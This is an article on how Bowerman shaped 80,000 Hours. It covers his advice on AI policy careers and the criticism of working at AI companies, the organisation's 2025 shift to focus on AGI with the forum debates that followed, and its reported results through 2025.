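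Money could make leaving harder. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) describes with dismay how the company's November 2026 IPO turned some of its staff into multimillionaires and billionaires. Wealth can make a government salary easier to accept, but unsold shares are a reason to stay and to want the company to do well. Federal law generally bars executive-branch officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, so a former employee who still held shares would usually have to sell them or stay out of decisions about the company.

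The job also involves a conflict of interest, because a company's policy team deals with laws that could cost the company a lot of money, and managers may expect the team to argue against those laws. Bowerman doesn't address this in any of his five reasons. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI employees have objected to the company's political activities. The company responded with clarifications and commitments, so employees can sometimes influence these activities from the inside.

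The conflict may extend to the people giving the advice. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Williams and Shultz both criticise the movement's ties to the industry in general, and neither argues about whether a policy specialist should start at a company or in Washington.

Other critics worry that taking these jobs speeds up dangerous AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that safety research at AI companies creates a false sense of security and encourages them to build more powerful systems. Another complained that 80,000 Hours' job board didn't warn applicants about past risky behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone replying for the job board said it wouldn't list a job it thought was harmful overall, even if a careful person might do less harm in it than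 someone else. This dispute was about the job board, and much of it concerned technical safety work, so it applies less directly to policy staff. They don't build models, although they could speed up AI by winning their company weaker rules.

80,000 Hours has become much more cautious about these jobs than Bowerman was in 2023, when he advised people to strongly consider any policy offer from a top company. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* calls them an important option with great potential for career growth, but warns that they carry a risk of substantial harm and that people should probably avoid some roles. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". The organisation worries that financial and social incentives make it harder to think objectively about the risks, and it wants people to be willing to leave if they conclude that their work is harmful.

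His fifth reason has held up best, since 80,000 Hours still says that experience in industry or technical research is often more valuable in government than a generic policy background. His third reason is the most doubtful, because moving into government now depends more on politics and on what someone does with their shares.

### Choosing between three offers

Suppose an American with a computer science degree and several years of software experience has three offers: a job on an AI company's policy team, a fellowship in a congressional office, and a place in a machine learning PhD program at a top-ten department.

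Bowerman ranks the company job above the fellowship if the two are similarly senior, but they might not be. A junior member of a company's policy team may spend most of their time preparing material for senior colleagues, whereas in a small congressional office the same person might be the only one with technical training. Bowerman had heard of people with science backgrounds becoming responsible for important issues outside their expertise simply because colleagues assumed they knew the most about anything technical. This gives a fellow early influence, but also many opportunities to make mistakes.

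Bowerman doesn't clearly rank the doctorate against the company job. He says only that someone who can get into such a department should consider technical safety, and that people with both technical expertise and political skill could be very valuable in government. The doctorate therefore makes most sense for someone who wants to do research and is unusually good at it.

One drawback of a doctorate is the time it takes. A five-year doctorate that starts in 2027 will end in 2032, while 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible that companies will develop AGI by 2030. Students can publish useful work before they graduate, but universities can't match the companies' computing power. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation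 FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". A strong candidate might do better to apply directly to a safety team.

For someone whose goal is government, the fellowship now looks at least as good as the company job. They would find out fairly quickly whether they like Washington, without gaining a financial stake in the industry, and could still join a company afterwards. The main drawback is that a job in Congress nearly always ties someone to a party, so they should choose the office carefully.

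### Junior or senior people, research or advocacy

All this advice is for people near the start of their careers, who may not be the ones the field needs most. In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours admitted it might be overestimating the value of junior roles. It agreed with critics that a shortage of senior people was often the bigger problem, but still thought helping people into junior roles was worthwhile. It also doubted it could switch to advising senior people, because advice on choosing a career appeals mostly to those under 30. It hoped headhunting would help fill senior posts, although it had little evidence yet that this worked.

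The objection is stronger now. Someone who read Bowerman's article in 2019 and immediately started a two-year master's could have about five years of experience today. Someone who starts a three-year law degree in autumn 2027 won't finish until 2030. If the most important decisions are made around then, that person will be too junior to affect most of them.

Bowerman expects political appointees to have the most influence over AI policy. They often come from industry, universities and think tanks, so an experienced person can skip much of the civil service ladder, though he warns that this route is extremely competitive. An established lawyer or engineer who moves into AI policy now could be useful much sooner than a student, but his ranking of early-career routes offers them little apart from the fellowships for mid-career technologists.

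People also disagree about what new recruits should do. In 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. The contributor thought that AI companies' bad incentives were already well understood, and that changing them would take political effort. Reversing the ratio without adding anyone would require moving half the field from research to advocacy.

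That is a big change to base on one person's count, especially as the contributor had a stake in the answer, having promoted model legislation. Many think-tank staff also both write reports and persuade officials to act on them. Still, the argument exposes a gap in Bowerman's ranking. He mentions advocacy organisations as places where people in policy might work, but none of his seven routes starts at one. He ranks graduate research third and would like dozens or perhaps hundreds of academics to study AI policy.

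80,000 Hours has since moved somewhat towards the critics' position. In *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, it lists AI safety advocacy as a separate career path. It also says in its guidance on government that putting ideas into practice is often harder than coming up with them. That is a reason to work as congressional staff or regulators, who turn proposals into rules that work, as well as in advocacy.

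Bowerman's article is a better guide to whom he would recruit than the 80,000 Hours survey he worked on, because the survey reports its respondents' views, which he may not share.

### Advice for people who aren't American

In 2019 Bowerman told non-Americans that some of the best long-term US positions "won't be open to you". By 2023 the advice was only that these jobs may be much harder for them to get. He still thinks US policy work is worth considering, especially for someone who might become a citizen. He also suggests working in universities, think tanks or the British civil service, or specialising in China and AI.

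In its 2026 guidance, 80,000 Hours says that most federal jobs require citizenship. Many think tanks accept foreigners, and some congressional offices accept green card holders, though congressional jobs are already competitive and are harder to get without citizenship.

When 80,000 Hours announced the article on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019, a reader asked whether similar work in the European Union might be a good option for non-Americans. Bowerman replied that it was likely to be valuable and that more AI expertise there would be very helpful. But he cautioned that few, if any, of the top AI companies were based in the EU apart from DeepMind, which would soon be outside it because of Brexit. He thought British citizens might do better to work on British policy. Where companies are based matters less for regulation, though, because the EU can set rules for any company that sells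 there.

*AI policy careers in the EU*, a later post by someone else on the same forum, adapts his guide for Europeans. It covers which jobs to aim for and how to get into them. Its author had no personal experience of the field and relied on conversations with people in EU institutions and national governments, much as Bowerman had relied on interviews with American officials.

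## Why he turned 80,000 Hours towards AGI

Fourteen months after becoming chief executive, Bowerman narrowed the focus of 80,000 Hours. He and the organisation announced the change on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 March 2025, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. From then on, staff would put their proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI, and would do little or no research on careers in unrelated areas.

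80,000 Hours had already ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. But some of its services had followed that ranking much more closely than others, and many people still used the organisation as a general guide to doing good. Bowerman co-signed the post on the organisation's behalf, and several colleagues defended it in the comments, so his own replies there are better evidence of his personal views.

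### The argument for narrowing

The announcement rests on three premises. AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. The laws and norms around AGI are still unsettled, so people can shape them. And few people are working to reduce the risks.

The second premise still holds for US federal law, because Congress has done so little. On the third, 80,000 Hours (2026) estimates that only a few thousand people work on these risks, compared with millions on conventional social issues. AI gets far more attention within effective altruism, but 80,000 Hours recruits well beyond the movement, so the global figure matters more.

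Bowerman and his colleagues also argued that they didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and that every article on another subject took someone away from it. They needed this argument because the three premises, even if true, don't show that a careers charity should stop writing about other problems. Adding a non-AI vacancy to the job board takes much less staff time, so they planned to keep doing that.

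They conceded in the announcement that they were "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and that other problems would become more neglected as a result. They also said that not everyone who wants to maximise the impact of their career should work on AI. For people with other priorities, they pointed to the careers services Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, and suggested that someone start a new one for biosecurity or nuclear security.

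### What Bowerman means by AGI

Whether AGI by 2030 is plausible depends on what counts as AGI. Bowerman uses a 2024 definition from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who call an AI system "competent AGI" if it performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This is a lower bar than in his article on US policy, where AGI has to outperform people at most economically valuable work. He also thinks AI could become strategically important before it meets the definition, for example by automating AI research.

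He had defined AGI in a footnote to the underlying strategy document, but he and his colleagues cut the definition from the forum version to save space. The post therefore gave a date for AGI without defining the term.

The post supported the date with forecasts from the website Metaculus and the views of insiders at AI companies, who know things that outsiders don't but also have a financial interest in the technology. It also cited two research groups, Epoch for its analysis of what might limit the growth of AI models and Convergence Analysis for its discussion of the arguments. The person who wrote the Convergence discussion was about to join 80,000 Hours.

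A commenter called David objected strongly to the Metaculus forecast. An AI system could meet the forecast's criteria by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person. None of this requires working on something for weeks or learning a new job as fast as a person would.

Bowerman agreed that the forecast was "a mediocre proxy for AGI". He noted that the question includes robotics, which his definition leaves out, and omits long-term planning, which he thinks matters. He had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved, and said it was the closest proxy he had found on a public prediction market. According to his colleague Cody, the forecast moved from around 2056 to 2058 in March 2022 to 2030 by the time of the announcement. Even a flawed question can show that forecasters have changed their minds, but they may have changed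 them mostly about tests and model cars, so the shift is weaker evidence about AI that can do a skilled person's job.

### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

80,000 Hours kept the 2030 date on its website through January 2026. It then revised *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* to say that companies could plausibly develop AGI "within the next decade". In a footnote, it says that it still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, though it gives neither period a probability above 50%.

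This means the organisation puts the chance of AGI by 2030 below 50%. The footnote would fit a split of 25% by 2030, 40% between 2030 and 2035, and 35% later or never. It would also fit 45%, 48% and 7%, so readers can't infer much from it about the overall chance of AGI by 2035. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours says that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive work will likely exist by 2040 and potentially much sooner. It chose 2040 so that the page wouldn't go out of date quickly, and tells readers not to treat that date as its current view. Bowerman didn't sign either text, so his estimate could differ.

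The strategy can make sense even if AGI by 2030 is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of AI-focused work is worth 10 units if AGI arrives by then and 2 if it doesn't, while a year of broader work is worth 4 either way. If *p* is the chance of AGI by 2030, the AI-focused year is worth 2 + 8*p* on average, which is more than 4 whenever *p* is above 25%. A modest delay in AGI's expected arrival might not change the decision, but a drop in *p* to below 25% would reverse it.

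### What changed in practice

The podcast changed most. In a comment setting out tentative plans for each service, Bowerman said he expected about 80% of episodes to focus on AI, up from roughly 40% over the previous two years. His colleague Luisa gave a lower figure for 2024 alone, about 12 of 38 main-feed episodes. If the podcast kept releasing 38 episodes a year, an 80% share would leave about eight for other topics, compared with 26 in 2024.

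The website's writers no longer started articles on subjects unrelated to AGI. They kept the old ones online but planned to promote them less. New visitors would still go first to the career guide, which teaches general principles for choosing a career. 80,000 Hours prepared a new edition of the guide, with two added chapters on AI, for Penguin Random House to publish in May 2026.

Advising changed less, because advisors had for several years favoured people interested in AI. They would still talk to people who wanted to work on other problems, such as animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for them. The job board's staff also raised the bar for roles unrelated to AI. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, they would rely more on automated searches and on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which recommends charities. Headhunting already focused on AI, and 80,000 Hours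 planned to expand it.

Staff decide what falls within the new strategy by asking how much a piece of work would help AI go better, rather than how closely it relates to AI. Work on pandemics can qualify because AI could make biological weapons easier to design.

Bowerman also had to decide which AI problems deserved the most attention. By 2026, 80,000 Hours was focusing on AI systems that seek power against people's wishes, extreme concentration of power in human hands, and biological risks that AI makes worse.

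### Whether to pause AI instead

Some critics thought the new strategy didn't go far enough. In the comments on the announcement, Greg Colbourn doubted that a safe transition to AGI was possible. He wanted a significant share of resources to go towards stopping its development, for example through an enforced global treaty.

Bowerman agreed that more time to prepare would be really useful, all else equal. But he was more excited about other ways of reducing the risk, because he doubted that a "really effective" pause was tractable. He also guessed that his P(doom), the probability he assigned to AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction, was lower than Colbourn's. He gave no number and said he didn't have the capacity to discuss the pros and cons.

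Colbourn replied that a pause might be unlikely but was still much more tractable than surviving AGI without one. He wrote that most people in effective altruism put the probability of doom at around 1% to 20%, and that nobody had properly justified such low figures. Bowerman's brief answer doesn't meet this challenge. To defend his position, he would have to compare the chance that a pause works with the chance that safety research and regulation work without one, and he estimated neither.

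Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, argued that there was no credible path to safe AGI in the time available and that 80,000 Hours should campaign to shut down its development. He also blamed the organisation for encouraging people to join AI companies, and thought those people had failed to change the companies' safety cultures. One of Bowerman's colleagues replied that working out how to pause or slow AI would fall within the new strategy. But the colleague was less pessimistic than Miller about making AGI safe, and more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to give up such a commercially exciting technology.

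### The loss to other causes

Nick Laing, a commenter who works on global health and development, asked why 80,000 Hours couldn't keep AI as its top priority while covering other problems too. He thought the narrower focus would bring fewer people into effective altruism, and that the announcement was tone-deaf towards people whose work it pushed aside.

Bowerman apologised for the hurt and said he wished he had done more to prevent it. He replied that 80,000 Hours exists to help solve the world's most pressing problems rather than to get people into effective altruism, but added that he might be wrong about the strategy. He didn't expect the whole movement to follow, and noted that the Centre for Effective Altruism still wanted to promote the movement's general principles.

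Laing answered that, whatever its purpose, 80,000 Hours plays an enormous role in bringing people in. A 2024 survey of the movement supports him. In it, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved, more than named anything else, according to 80,000 Hours' (2025) review of 2023 to mid-2025. Chana Messinger, who runs its video programme, accepted that the shift was "definitely a hit" to recruitment but thought it worthwhile overall.

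Losing a broad audience could also leave the AI field with fewer recruits. One commenter, Romain, had found 80,000 Hours while looking for general advice on doing good, and was fairly sure he would have skipped a site about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority and gave the largest share of his donations to AI. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours planned to keep presenting itself as a general guide to impactful careers and to test different ways of introducing AI.

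An organiser at the University of Chicago said the group would probably stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. The organisers had already felt uncomfortable describing it as a service for every cause when they knew how much it favoured AI. Another commenter thought it was better for 80,000 Hours to be open about its preference for AI than to keep appearing neutral.

A commenter called Zach, who works on AI full-time, also raised a philosophical objection. He argued that ranking existential risk above global health or factory farming requires longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important things people can do. Colbourn replied that nobody needs longtermism to want to avoid being killed, which is true but doesn't settle the ranking. If only people and animals alive in the near future count, money spent on reducing extinction risk has to compete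 with cheap ways of preventing disease and animal suffering now. 80,000 Hours says that longtermism is one of its assumptions, and readers who reject it have less reason to accept the ranking.

### A separate organisation for AI

Another commenter, Rocky, liked the AI strategy but proposed pursuing it through a sister organisation with its own name, while a smaller version of the broad service continued as 80,000 Hours. She argued that smaller projects couldn't quickly replace the search rankings, trust and recognition that 80,000 Hours had built over 13 years. She added that if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed its specialists in nuclear and biological risk to be as effective as possible immediately, whether or not they believed in short timelines.

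Cody, not Bowerman, wrote the long reply to her. He agreed about nuclear and biological risks and said a separate website was still possible. But he said the main decision was what to do with 80,000 Hours' existing staff and website, which didn't reflect how urgent the staff thought AI was. He accepted that a narrower focus could lose some of the traditional audience and might even reduce the organisation's impact on AI. But by staying broad, 80,000 Hours could miss new audiences and fail to tell people what it really believed. Bowerman quoted part of this reply to Laing, including the point that the organisation had put AI first for years.

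Two other commenters summed up the dispute. One said the movement needs a careers organisation covering every cause, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. The other said it also urgently needs one that is very good at AI, and that perhaps only 80,000 Hours could provide this quickly. The choice depends on which gap someone else could fill sooner. Probably Good already offered broad advice, while 80,000 Hours had years of experience and contacts in AI. This favours Bowerman's choice if AGI is close, but his choice leaves a much smaller organisation to rebuild the broad audience.

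In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, the forum user BiologyTranslated argued that an early warning would have given other careers services time to prepare. BiologyTranslated had moved from clinical medicine towards biosecurity with help from 80,000 Hours, and doubted that an AI-only service would have had the same effect. A commenter replied that the announcement mostly stated what had long been true, and that its blunt honesty made it easier for young people to form their own opinions.

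### What would make him change course

A commenter called Håkon warned that if AI stalled at impressive but clearly non-transformative abilities, 80,000 Hours' credibility could suffer for years. Arden Koehler, who leads the website team, accepted this. She said slower progress would probably be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world, and that she would still feel good about having expressed an uncertain view honestly. Another commenter pointed out that 80,000 Hours would also gain credibility if it proved right.

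One forum user asked for a specific commitment to return to a broader focus if the short timelines proved wrong, for example if AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated test by 2030. In the announcement, Bowerman and his colleagues had said only that they planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong and would set a reasonably high threshold for changing it. The revised strategy page still describes this as a plan and lists no signs.

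80,000 Hours pushed its headline timeline back by about five years and kept its strategy. That may well have been the right decision, but because it hadn't committed to a specific test in advance, outsiders can't easily tell whether this was a reasonable update or a reluctance to admit that the bet is failing.

### Results so far

The main evidence on Bowerman's leadership is 80,000 Hours' own review of 2023 to mid-2025. The staff admit that it is more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because they kept it short and challenges are harder to write about clearly. He took over in January 2024, so only the last column below covers a year under him, and that whole year predates the AGI strategy.

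| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Cost | $6.66 million | $9.09 million | $10.38 million |
| Hours people spent with its content | 445,955 | 531,374 | 578,733 |
| Applications for advice | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Average usefulness rating of advice, out of 7 | 5.88 | 5.91 | 6.03 |

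Costs grew faster than the audience, so the total cost per hour of engagement rose from about $14.90 in 2022 to $17.90 in 2024. The comparison is crude because the costs include advising, headhunting and the job board, while the hours don't.

In the first part of 2025, engagement was more than double the total for all of 2024, mostly because of video. A 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. That is a large audience for an AI safety charity, but watching a film is a much smaller step than changing careers. 80,000 Hours had already cut back on online advertising and YouTube sponsorships, after spending $4.8 million on them over two and a half years, because they weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted.

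Job placements are closer to what Bowerman is trying to achieve. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, and thought the true number could be up to three times higher. In its update for the second half of 2025, it reported that a later survey of 91 organisations had found about 181 more placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, the board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates, although the number of weaker applicants had also grown. Some of the people placed would have found the same jobs without the board.

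The headhunters ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and learned of 24 placements in which their work made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. In 15 cases from 2025, they thought the role would probably have gone unfilled without them. Their evidence was that the employer hadn't been considering the candidate and the candidate hadn't applied by another route. This shows the headhunters found someone new, but the employer might still have hired somebody else without their help.

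Automation, one of the aims of the 2025 strategy, has had mixed results. By mid-2025 an AI system had cut the staff time for a search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. But by early 2026 the team had shifted from developing fully automated searches to developing ones that people run with AI's help, because it thought a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones.
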